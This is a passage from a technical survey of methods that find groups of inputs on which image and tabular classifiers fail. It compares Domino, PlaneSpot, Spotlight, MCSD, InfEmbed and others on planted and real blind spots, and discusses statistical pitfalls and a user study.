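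Some phrase always scores highest, so even a random collection of photographs gets a description. The tester still has to look at the images to check that the phrase fits. Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, so a tester can use it without seeing the classifier's inner workings.

### PlaneSpot and Barlow

PlaneSpot works on one true class at a time. For the class "dog", it takes the classifier's representation of each dog image and compresses it to two coordinates with scvis. It rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in "dog" multiplied by a weight w. It then groups the images into clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to these three coordinates. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.

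The third coordinate, confidence, serves the same purpose as labels and predictions in Domino. Every member of the class has the same true label, so low confidence in "dog" indicates an error or a near miss. In the ten-photograph example, the clustering would leave out the white cats, and the white dogs would differ from the black ones in both colour and confidence. Confidence also provides more information than a predicted label, since a dog scored 45% for "dog" and one scored 2% may have the same prediction.

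PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by

error rate × number of errors.

A cluster with 8 errors in 10 images scores 6.4, one with 30 in 100 scores 9, and one with 40 in 400 scores 4. The 100-image cluster therefore ranks first, ahead of the small cluster with the highest error rate and the large one with the most errors.

Barlow ranks groups in the same order. Singla and colleagues multiply a group's error rate by its share of all the errors, which only divides every score by the total number of errors. Barlow finds its groups differently, by training a shallow decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features, to predict which images of a class the classifier gets wrong. The features come from a network trained on images with small worst-case changes, because people can more easily see what such a network's features respond to. Barlow shows the images that activate a feature most, a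 heatmap of the relevant area, and an image altered to strengthen the feature.

For purses in ImageNet, the tree split on a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. The classifier misclassified 41.8% of the images with low values of this feature, compared with 30.9% of all purses, and the low-value images accounted for 64% of the errors. From these figures, this group made up about 47% of the purses, and the error rate on the others was about 21%. So the classifier failed about twice as often when the buckle seemed to be missing, but it still got most of those images right. This analysis used ImageNet's training images, which number about 1,300 per class compared with 50 in the validation set. The network had not fitted these images perfectly, so there were errors to study, but they may differ from its errors on new images.

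### Searching for one region at a time

Domino and PlaneSpot divide up all the data, although the tester cares only about the parts that fail. Spotlight instead looks for a single region with a high average loss. It gives each input the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0),

so the weight is 1 at the centre and 0 beyond a certain radius, which τ controls. Spotlight adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss. On its own this would shrink the region onto the single worst input, so the weights must add up to at least a chosen size. d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, after finding that the smallest regions had no visible theme and the largest included too much. To find another region, the method lowers each input's loss in proportion to its weight in the last one and searches again.

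The team ran Spotlight on a classifier of Amazon reviews trained only on English sentences. The first region it found contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative, and the second contained long-winded reviews of novels. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a four- or five-star review that complained about a useless CD. Someone who read only the worst errors would have found the bad labels but missed the Spanish reviews.

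Without access to labels for age or race, Spotlight found five regions in a balanced set of face photographs. These contained profile views, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. However, the researchers judged these themes by inspection, and they described their results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset as more ambiguous.

A ball cannot follow a group that forms a long curve. MCSD, the method that Yu and colleagues built on their measure of compactness, uses a neighbour graph instead. It gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

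Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i and 0 if it isn't. The first sum rewards errors and the second rewards links inside the slice. The weights may add up to at most a proportion α of the dataset. A solver finds the best weights, and the inputs with the highest ones form the slice. To find a second slice, the tester removes the first and repeats the search.

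Suppose a slice is limited to three photographs. Three unrelated errors with a loss of 4 each score 12, because no links join them. Three white dogs with a loss of 3 each score 9 + 6λ if each is linked to the other two, so MCSD picks them if λ is above 0.5. But if λ is too large, the links outweigh the losses. If only four links joined the white dogs, they would score 9 + 4λ, and three black dogs with all six links but no loss would win once λ exceeded 4.5.

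Domino and PlaneSpot need class predictions or confidence scores, whereas MCSD needs only a loss for each input, so it can also find failures in tasks such as object detection, where the output is a set of boxes around objects. Its main drawback is that the tester has to choose α and λ.

### Errors with the same cause in the training data

All the methods above group errors by some similarity between the inputs. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that the errors in a slice should have the same cause in the training data. Two errors belong together if the same training examples pushed the classifier towards both.

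Their method, InfEmbed, relies on influence functions. These estimate how much the loss on a test input z would change if someone removed a training example z′ and retrained the classifier. The estimate, up to a constant, is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in the classifier's weight space that raises this loss fastest. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. A training example with positive influence helps on z, because removing it would raise the loss, while one with negative influence does harm.

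With a million training examples, listing the influence of each one on a test input would take a million numbers. InfEmbed therefore approximates H⁻¹ and compresses each gradient into an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test input's embedding approximates the influence of that example on that input. Wang and colleagues prove that test inputs with close embeddings have similar influences from the whole training set. InfEmbed then runs k-means on the embeddings of the test inputs.

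A simple case shows why this separates errors from correct predictions. If the method uses only the last layer and ignores the curvature, the similarity of two test inputs is

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (x · x′),

where x is the representation, y is the true label written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and p contains the predicted probabilities. If the classifier gives a white dog a 98% probability of being a cat, y − p is (0.98, −0.98). For a black dog that it classifies correctly with 99% confidence, y − p is only (0.01, −0.01). The first factor is 1.92 for two such white dogs and about 0.02 for a white dog and a black one. Confident correct predictions all have embeddings close to zero, so confident errors stand out, and the factor x · x′ then separates errors on dissimilar inputs. This gives slices with similar labels and predictions without a weight like Domino's γ.

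Inputs that fail for the same reason don't always look like one kind of input to a person. If a classifier has learned that pale images show cats, it may mistake both a white dog and a black dog photographed in snow for cats. InfEmbed could then group the two images together, though a person would describe them as different kinds of photograph.

For each failing slice, the method also lists "slice opponents", the training examples whose total influence on it is most negative. This is the most direct link between a blind spot and the training data that any of these methods provides. In the earlier logistic example, if we again ignore curvature, the influence of one example on another has the same sign as the dot product of their values of y × x. This value is (−3, 1) for a white dog and (3, 1) for both black dogs and white cats, so the dot product is −8. The opponents are therefore ordinary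 animals with correct labels, and there is little reason to remove them. The missing white dogs can't appear on the list, because only examples in the training set have an influence. If the training set contained white dogs labelled "cat", with y × x equal to (3, −1), their dot product with a white dog would be −10, and they would count as more harmful than the ordinary animals at the same level of confidence. Slice opponents therefore seem better suited to finding wrong labels than gaps in the data.

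InfEmbed also needs access to the training data and the classifier's inner workings, which third-party testers often don't have. A variant for testers who don't know how many clusters to ask for keeps splitting the data until it finds groups that are larger than a chosen size and have accuracy below a chosen level.

### Concepts, medical records and objects

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to make slices easier to interpret. CB-SLICE, the concept-based method of Konforti and colleagues, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the misclassified inputs. Like Domino, it favours uniform slices, which here means that an input's slice membership should predict both its true concepts and the concepts the model assigned to it. For example, one slice might contain asymmetric moles that the model classified as symmetric. To explain a slice, the method switches each concept on and off and selects the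 concepts that most change membership in that slice.

CB-SLICE ranks its slices by the average of two scores, with a penalty for very small slices. One score measures how consistently a slice's members receive the same wrong prediction, and the other measures how close together they lie. The ranking doesn't use the error rate, because slices contain only misclassified images. But thirty misclassified moles on dark skin are a serious blind spot if the test set contains 40 moles on dark skin, and not if it contains 3,000. To judge how serious a slice is, a tester therefore has to go back to the correctly classified images as well.

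Liu and colleagues extended Domino to the records that accompany medical images. They turned the scanner's metadata into short sentences, then used a network trained on biomedical images and text to embed these sentences, the X-ray and the written report. They joined the embeddings with equal weight, reduced their dimension and fitted Domino's mixture model with at most five slices. To explain a slice, they looked for words more prominent in its records than in those of correctly classified images of the same class.

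The words pointed to the faults the team had planted. They included "tube" and "line" when the fault involved medical devices, and "lateral" when the training data contained few positive side-view images. When the team had corrupted the labels of frontal images, the word was "portable", which makes sense only to someone who knows that portable machines take frontal X-rays. The side-view result is the least surprising because the metadata recorded the view, so a tester could have compared error rates by view without clustering.

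In the test with corrupted labels, more than half of the mixture's runs with metadata alone produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the planted group's small size (20% of the test set) and to a larger number of badly classified negative images that dominated the clustering. In a preliminary run, clustering only the misclassified images in each class, as CB-SLICE does, worked much better.

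*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025) finds failures on individual objects within an image. An object detector may find nine bicycles in a street scene and miss the one behind a car, so evaluating only the image as a whole would hide the pattern. Instead of clustering, the method uses a language model to generate conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of objects in the dataset. A second model, which processes images and text, then checks whether each object meets the condition. The probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" is the matching score, between 0 and 1.

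If a condition causes errors, the error rate should rise with the matching score. GH-ESD takes the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them, fits a straight line to the errors in a sliding window, and accepts the condition if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2. This test looks too easy to pass when the windows are small. For example, if five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails only on the last, that one error produces a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. GH-ESD also has a version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation between scores and errors, which seems a sounder test.

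### Searching over named attributes

When the data come as a table with named columns, a search can start from descriptions instead of having to find them afterwards. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, define a slice as a combination of attribute values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". Their system, Slice Finder, tests each slice against the rest of the data in two ways. A t-test checks whether the difference in average loss is larger than chance would explain. The effect size measures how large it is:

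√2 × (average loss on the slice − average loss on the rest) / √(variance on the slice + variance on the rest).

If the average losses are 0.6 and 0.3 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the effect size is 0.6. Both the effect size and a significance test are necessary, because in a very large dataset even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

Slice Finder begins with single attributes and adds one condition at a time. It ranks slices with fewer conditions first, then larger slices, then larger effects. Once it accepts a slice, it doesn't examine narrower versions of it. This keeps the list short but can leave out the real blind spot. Suppose a larger dataset had the same proportions as the ten photographs, with columns for species and coat colour and a loss of 1 for each error. The effect size is 1.22 for "dog" and 1.41 for "white". With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and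 colleagues used in some experiments, Slice Finder would return both and never reach "white dog", where every prediction is wrong. With a threshold of 1.5, it would reject the single attributes and find "white dog". Users can try both thresholds with the system's slider.

Testing many slices produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one, and a real search may involve thousands. Slice Finder controls this with a method called α-investing, which starts with a set allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever a test finds a significant result. This suits a search in which the number of tests isn't known in advance. The papers on Domino, PlaneSpot and Spotlight describe no comparable check.

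Chung and colleagues used k-means as a baseline and reported that its clusters had average effect sizes near zero. This is weaker evidence against clustering than it seems, because the clusters cover the whole dataset, so those with above-average loss are offset by the others, while Slice Finder returns only slices that have passed its threshold. Their stronger objection is that the members of a cluster can still vary a great deal on most attributes, so a person may be unable to describe the cluster.

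Photographs have no columns, but people or models that process images and text can now tag each image with attributes. A search then looks for combinations of tags with many errors, an approach that *FailureAtlas* (2025) calls "tag-then-slice". As in Slice Finder, an untagged property can't define a slice. The number of combinations also grows very quickly with the number of tags. *FailureAtlas* points out that these methods, like clustering, can search only the evaluation data they have.

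## How many of the true blind spots do these methods find?

A tester can check whether each group returned by a slice discovery method has a high error rate, but can't tell how many blind spots the method missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's blind spots. Making one would mean examining every coherent subset of the data, which Plumb and colleagues consider unrealistic. *HiBug2* (2025), which introduces a search over combinations of tags, also notes that error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard way to evaluate slice discovery methods.

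Researchers therefore plant blind spots. They choose a group, such as white dogs, and alter the training data so that the classifier fails on it. They then run a method without specifying the group and check whether the group appears in the output. If the classifier also has natural blind spots, finding them does not raise the method's score.

### What counts as finding a blind spot

The precision of a returned group is the share of its images that belong to the planted blind spot. Recall is the share of the blind spot's images that the method returned. Plumb and colleagues count a returned group as belonging to a blind spot if its precision reaches a threshold, usually 0.8. They count a blind spot as found if the groups that belong to it together reach a recall of at least 80%. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups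 that belong to no blind spot.

Suppose a classifier fails on 50 photographs of white dogs and on 40 other photographs of dogs in cages. A method returns four groups in this order, and no photograph appears in more than one group.

| Group | Photographs | White dogs | Caged dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Groups 1 and 2 have precisions of 0.9 and 0.8 and together contain 43 of the 50 white dogs, or 86%, so the method has found that blind spot. Group 3 has a precision of only 0.5, so the method has missed the caged dogs. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 2/4. If both thresholds were 0.5, group 3 would count, raising the discovery rate to 1 and lowering the false discovery rate to 1/4.

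Plumb and colleagues deliberately ask for more groups than there are blind spots, so they calculate the false discovery rate only over the groups needed to reach the discovery rate. With thresholds of 0.8, those are groups 1 and 2, and the false discovery rate is 0. A tester who read the whole list would still find half of the groups useless.

Most other benchmarks use precision-at-10. For each planted slice, they take the returned group that matches it best and calculate what fraction of the group's ten most typical members belong to the slice. If nine of the top ten photographs in group 1 show white dogs, the score is 0.9. The score would be the same whether the classifier failed on 50 white dogs or 5,000, so a high score doesn't mean that the method found most of the blind spot.

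Even when every failure is known, there can be more than one way to divide them into blind spots. Suppose a classifier fails on every dog that is white or in a cage. One could list the blind spots as "white dogs" and "caged dogs of other colours", or as "caged dogs" and "white dogs outside cages". Both lists cover the same photographs, but if white dogs in cages, white dogs outside cages and caged dogs of other colours are equally common, a method that returned the second list would have a discovery rate of 0 when scored against the first. Plumb and colleagues exclude such cases from their synthetic benchmark, but they may occur with real classifiers.

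### Rare, correlated and mislabelled slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark, now known as dcbench, from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice:

- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- A correlated slice arises when the label has a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with some other property, as pneumothorax has with chest drains.
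- A mislabelled slice is a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

They kept a trained classifier only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice than on other data. Since such a classifier may have other blind spots too, they also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the slice were random. This gave 1,235 settings. Their own method, Domino, identified the planted slice in 36% of them, and earlier methods did so in no more than 23%. A slice counted as identified if at least one returned group had high enough precision, regardless of how much of the slice that group missed.

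Yu and colleagues later compared four methods on the 886 settings that are publicly available, all of which use photographs. Their results for precision-at-10 were:

| Method | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |

The rare slices test missing data most directly. With MCSD, an average of about six of the ten most typical images (61.1%) belonged to the rare subclass, compared with fewer than two for PlaneSpot. Ten images chosen at random from the class would contain at most one on average, so even PlaneSpot did better than chance. Because MCSD's score is an average, it may have found most slices fairly well, or some perfectly and others not at all. Scores were lower for average precision, which takes account of more than the first ten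 images, with MCSD at 52.4% and Domino at 37.7% on rare slices.

These groups are also rare rather than absent. Some of their members are in the training data and others are in the data that the method searches. None of the four methods could find a group missing from both.

The low scores on correlated slices are surprising, because a much simpler method can do well on them. When Eyuboglu and colleagues grouped the inputs only by true label and predicted label, they recovered correlated slices better than Domino did. This makes sense if the classifier relies heavily on the shortcut. When a classifier judges species by coat colour, nearly all the dogs it labels "cat" are white, so that group is already the blind spot, and further clustering can only split it up.

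Domino's descriptions were correct about as often as its groups were. For photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 34.7% of rare slices, and in the top ten for 57.4%.

### Discovery rates on SpotCheck and real photographs

Plumb and colleagues generated their own test images so that they would know every blind spot. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, uses simple drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and the classifier has to decide whether a drawing contains a square. Six to eight features vary independently, such as the square's colour or the presence of text. A blind spot is a combination of five to seven features, for example orange striped squares with text on a speckled background.

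Each blind spot was planted by giving every training image with a particular combination of features the wrong label. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so few images could belong to unplanned blind spots. The test used 100 configurations with one to three blind spots each, and each method could return up to ten groups.

They then repeated the experiment with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the blind spots were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Networks trained on real photographs don't always learn the planted faults, so the team kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the network had learned every one. They also lowered both thresholds to 0.5. A smaller experiment used OpenImages, another photograph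 collection, with kinds of bird as the blind spots and a recall threshold of 0.3.

| Method | SpotCheck: discovery rate | SpotCheck: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On COCO, the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots, even though returning only half of a blind spot's images counted as finding it. The COCO figures seem a better guide to practice than the SpotCheck ones because real photographs vary in far more ways than the drawings do, and because the team, like a tester with an unfamiliar classifier, could not tune the methods for each COCO configuration. There is no false discovery rate for COCO, because a group that matches no planted blind spot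 might be a naturally occurring blind spot.

### Which blind spots the methods miss

When a SpotCheck classifier had more blind spots, all four methods found a smaller share of them and had higher false discovery rates. Discovery rates generally fell on COCO too. Earlier evaluations mostly used classifiers with one planted blind spot, so they probably overstate how well the methods would do on a classifier with several. The number of blind spots can also change which method looks best. On COCO, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when the classifier had a single broad blind spot, but worse when it had several.

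Narrow blind spots were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight on SpotCheck, and for all four methods on COCO. They also contain fewer images. Each SpotCheck feature takes its two values about equally often, so each extra condition roughly halves the number of images, and a blind spot with seven conditions has about a quarter as many as one with five. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of having more conditions from the effect of having fewer images.

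Every method was also less likely to find a blind spot that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own representation, were less affected by the choice of feature than Domino and Barlow, which use an outside network.

Tuning strongly affected how many blind spots the methods found. In a separate set of 20 SpotCheck configurations, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.57 when it ignored the classifier's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight. Spotlight's rate was 0.88 when the minimum region size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. The 1% and 2% settings had the same average but differed in how well they found narrow and broad blind spots, so perhaps no single setting finds all of a classifier's blind spots. Plumb and colleagues could choose good settings because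 they knew the true blind spots. A tester without that knowledge could easily lose nearly half of the discoveries by choosing a poor setting.

Many of the misses occurred because a method merged separate blind spots into one group. On average, 57% of the images in the blind spots that PlaneSpot missed were in merged groups, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. The team looked at ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases and in eight of them could see the blind spots as separate regions of its two-dimensional map. In those eight cases, the clustering step had merged blind spots that the representation kept separate, so a person looking at the map might have done better.

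Whether merged blind spots count as missed depends on the precision threshold. If a method puts two equally large blind spots into one group and adds nothing else, the group has a precision of 0.5 for each. The method has then found neither at a threshold of 0.8, but both at a threshold of 0.5. A merged group still leads a tester to real errors, but the tester may look for one cause when there are two.

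### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues at Apple built a benchmark from real errors instead of planted ones. They ran four object detectors and a network that outlines objects on about 12,000 images and collected the mistakes. Three researchers used these to define 42 slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices. The team then replaced every prediction outside the slices with the correct answer. This makes the test clean, but also easier than a search in practice, because no scattered errors remain to obscure the slices.

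On the detection slices, GH-ESD, the paper's own method, had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. The paper also estimates recall over whole slices, which few others have done. GH-ESD returned 102 slices, with a recall of 90% (the share of true slices related to a returned one) and a precision of 74% (the share of returned slices related to a true one). HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, with a recall of 71% and a precision of 36%. Few testers would read a list that long, so HiBug2's recall in practice would depend on how well the list was ranked.

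The 90% figure needs some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that decided whether two slices were related, also generates GH-ESD's candidate conditions. Being related is a looser requirement than containing the same objects. And the researchers could define only the slices they noticed, so the figure may be too high for failures that people find hard to recognise.

A long list of slices can also exaggerate the number of separate faults. In *HiBug2*'s experiment, repairing one slice improved the model's performance on other slices that shared some of its tags. The paper concludes that its slices aren't distinct bugs.

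Konforti and colleagues trained classifiers to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 3. They created one blind spot by deliberately including few pairs of twos in the training data. The other was pairs of ones that weren't red, because 90% of the pairs of ones were red. With a standard network, precision-at-10 averaged over the two blind spots was 0.55 for HiBug2, 0.44 for Domino, 0.33 for GEORGE and 0.00 for Spotlight. CB-SLICE, the team's own method, scored 0.95 and 1.00 on two versions of a concept bottleneck model. But the model's list of concepts included the value of each digit and the colour red, so those concepts could describe both blind spots exactly.

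The same paper shows that precision-at-10 can be much higher than precision across the whole group. For Domino on Waterbirds with a standard network, 53% of the top ten images belonged to the planted slice, but only 5% of the whole group did. A tester might recognise the problem from the first ten images, but anyone who used the whole group to retrain the classifier would be using mostly the wrong images.

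### Why the rankings disagree

PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck, COCO and OpenImages, but last on all three kinds of slice in dcbench. Spotlight beat Domino on SpotCheck and lost to it on COCO. Some of this variation comes from the representation each method uses. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own representation instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80, level with Spotlight. CLIP was trained on images from the web, so it probably suits COCO better than SpotCheck's drawings of striped squares.

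Eyuboglu and colleagues found the reverse on photographs. With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT each gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own representation. The gap was much smaller for correlated slices, presumably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it. A tester who suspects a rare group of photographs therefore has good reason to try an outside representation, though it may help little if the suspected problem is a shortcut.

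The scores also differ in that the discovery rate depends on whether a method returns most of a blind spot, while precision-at-10 depends on whether the ten examples it ranks highest are correct. This difference could explain some of PlaneSpot's fall, though nobody has tested this directly.

Scores also depend on the data being searched. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues measured a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino, but Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53. In the official validation set, the background doesn't predict the kind of bird, so birds on mismatched backgrounds are common. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation set from the training data, where only about 5% of images are mismatched. If Zhang and colleagues used the official set, that difference alone could explain much of the gap. The lower score is more relevant to a tester whose held-out data have the same skew as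 the training data.

Waterbirds has also become too easy a test to distinguish between the leading methods, at least as Zhang and colleagues used it. Domino, GH-ESD and two other methods all scored 1.00. On NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts, Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27 and GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69.

In each of these five evaluations, the team's own method scored best overall. This can happen without unfairness, since a team tends to build both its method and its test around its own idea of a blind spot. A method's results in other teams' tests therefore deserve more weight. Domino has the most such results, and they range from very good to poor.

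### Wrong labels in place of missing examples

The main limit of the SpotCheck and COCO results is that the team created every blind spot with wrong labels. They had tried the more natural approach of leaving a group out of the training data, but this never produced the intended blind spots in 50 SpotCheck configurations. Randomly flipping labels with a probability of 30% produced them in 5 of the 50, and raising the probability to 50% produced them in 36.

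Leaving out training examples probably failed to create blind spots in SpotCheck because its features vary independently. Even without orange striped squares, the presence of a square is still the only reliable guide to the label, and the network learns it. A gap in the data seems to do most harm when the network can rely on a misleading shortcut, such as coat colour, and SpotCheck has none.

Planting blind spots with wrong labels may also make them easier to find. A network trained to get orange striped squares wrong and blue ones right has to represent the difference between them. A network that has never seen a white dog does not have to distinguish white dogs from white cats. If this matters, SpotCheck favours methods that use the classifier's own representation, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight. Their low scores on dcbench's rare slices fit that explanation. PlaneSpot also came last on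 the mislabelled slices, but at most 30% of the labels there were wrong, so training put less pressure on the networks to learn the distinction.

Plumb and colleagues also looked at some natural blind spots that earlier papers had reported in classifiers trained in the ordinary way. They compressed each classifier's representation to a two-dimensional map and coloured the images by confidence. Most of the blind spots were visible, including blond men in CelebA and ties without people in COCO. But many formed small clusters or odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would probably not return, and frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers. One blind spot, tiger cats not shown in close-up, did not appear on the map. The team knew what to look for, but a tester searching for an unknown blind spot would not.

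## When is a cluster of errors not a blind spot?

Slice discovery methods pick out groups that contain many errors, so a group they return can have a much higher error rate than inputs of that kind have overall. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. If the test set has 200 such photographs, a method could return just the 20 that the classifier gets wrong. The tester would see a coherent group with a 100% error rate and might conclude that the classifier fails on all zebras with people. If the classifier is also 90% accurate on everything else, zebras with people aren't a blind spot.

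In the extreme case, the group contains every error and nothing else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that anyone who defines a group after seeing the errors could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They call this overfitting. Such a group matches the observed errors perfectly but doesn't help predict new ones.

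### Errors that gather by chance

A group can also have a high error rate through luck. Suppose a classifier gets every input wrong with probability 10%, whatever kind of input it is, so it has no blind spots. A tester divides 1,000 inputs into 50 clusters of 20 without looking at the errors. A cluster contains two errors on average, and the probability that it contains five or more is about 4.3%. The probability that at least one of the 50 clusters does is

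1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89.

So the tester will usually find at least one cluster with an error rate of 25% or more. Since its members are similar, the tester can probably also describe what they have in common.

Clustering that takes account of the errors is more likely to produce high-error clusters by chance. If the overall error rate is 10%, about six of 60 neighbouring inputs will be errors. A method that can draw a 20-input cluster around all six will produce a cluster with a 30% error rate, without any unusual luck. PlaneSpot uses confidence scores and Domino uses labels and predictions, and both can shift cluster boundaries in this way.

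Fresh data help because their errors played no part in choosing the cluster. If the tester takes 20 new inputs from each cluster and accepts only clusters with five or more errors both times, the chance of accepting at least one of the 50 clusters falls from 89% to about 9%. This works only if the tester assigns new inputs to clusters without knowing whether the classifier got them right. Domino's mixture model assigns inputs to slices partly by their labels and predictions, so applying it to new data would group errors together again.

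Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more groups to test. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 50 clusters and a limit of 5%, the limit for each cluster is 0.1%, so a cluster of 20 inputs needs at least eight errors to pass. Real blind spots can also fail this test. A cluster with a true error rate of 30%, three times the average, would have eight or more errors only 23% of the time. With 100 inputs per cluster, the threshold would be 21 errors, and the same blind spot would pass about 98% of the time. A tester with few labelled examples of each kind therefore has to accept either false alarms or missed blind spots.

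### Significance tests without a correction

*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes an IBM tool that searches tables for slices such as "age 33 to 64". For each slice, the tool calculates a p-value, which is the probability that a random draw of the same size from the test set would contain as few correct predictions. It reports slices with a p-value below 0.05.

In a set of German credit records, the model classified 230 of 300 people correctly. In one slice of 21 people, it classified 14 correctly, compared with an expected 16.1. The p-value was about 0.19, so the tool did not report the slice. A slice of 63 people with 42 correct predictions would have the same accuracy but a p-value of about 0.03, so the tool would report it. At a given accuracy, the tool is more likely to report larger slices, and the test removes many small ones that mean little.

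The significance test doesn't adjust for the number of slices searched, which Ackerman and colleagues leave to future work. On the credit records, a search using decision trees produced 639 candidate slices, and 185 of them passed. The model had made only about 70 errors, so many of these slices must have contained the same errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 left 90 slices. The tool had also chosen the candidates for their low accuracy on the same records used in the test, so more than 5% of them would probably pass even if the errors were random.

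One reported slice consisted of the four applicants aged 21, and the model misclassified three of them (p = 0.038). Age under 25 was already a known source of bias in these data, which is better evidence for the slice than the four records are. Ackerman and colleagues suggest treating the p-value as an initial sanity check, which seems right.

### What people conclude from a slice

Even if the errors in a slice have a common cause, someone has to work out what it is. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people get this right. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any faults. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and kept each method's top four slices for each kind, 40 in all. As a baseline, they made 20 more groups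 by randomly choosing photographs in which the network had missed the object.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw up to 20 photographs from each of 12 groups and wrote a hypothesis for each group about what kind of photograph the network did badly on, which gave 180 hypotheses in total. Three people saw each group, and they didn't know which method had produced it.

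To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank the giraffe photographs by how well they fitted the description. They went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched, without looking at whether the network had classified them correctly. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on the matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs that best fitted "a photo of a giraffe".

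By this standard, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The first row of the table gives the rates by method, and the other rows show the results when the researchers changed the check.

| Check | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| As above, with another way of finding matches | 48% | 67% | 89% |

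The order of the three methods is the same in every row, which is good evidence that Domino's slices helped people more than random errors did. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant in any row. The percentages are much less certain. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, and these are easier for the network. For example, the network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The other way of finding matches ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the hypothesis than the object's plain name. It found more true matches, but these were harder for the network.

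The rates may also be generous because the matching photographs came from the same test images that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched. Some of them may therefore have been in the slice that prompted the hypothesis. A stricter test would use photographs that neither method had searched.

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random groups of errors. On average, they judged that their description fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs for a slice, compared with about nine for a random group. But the number that fitted was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about slices from the two methods.

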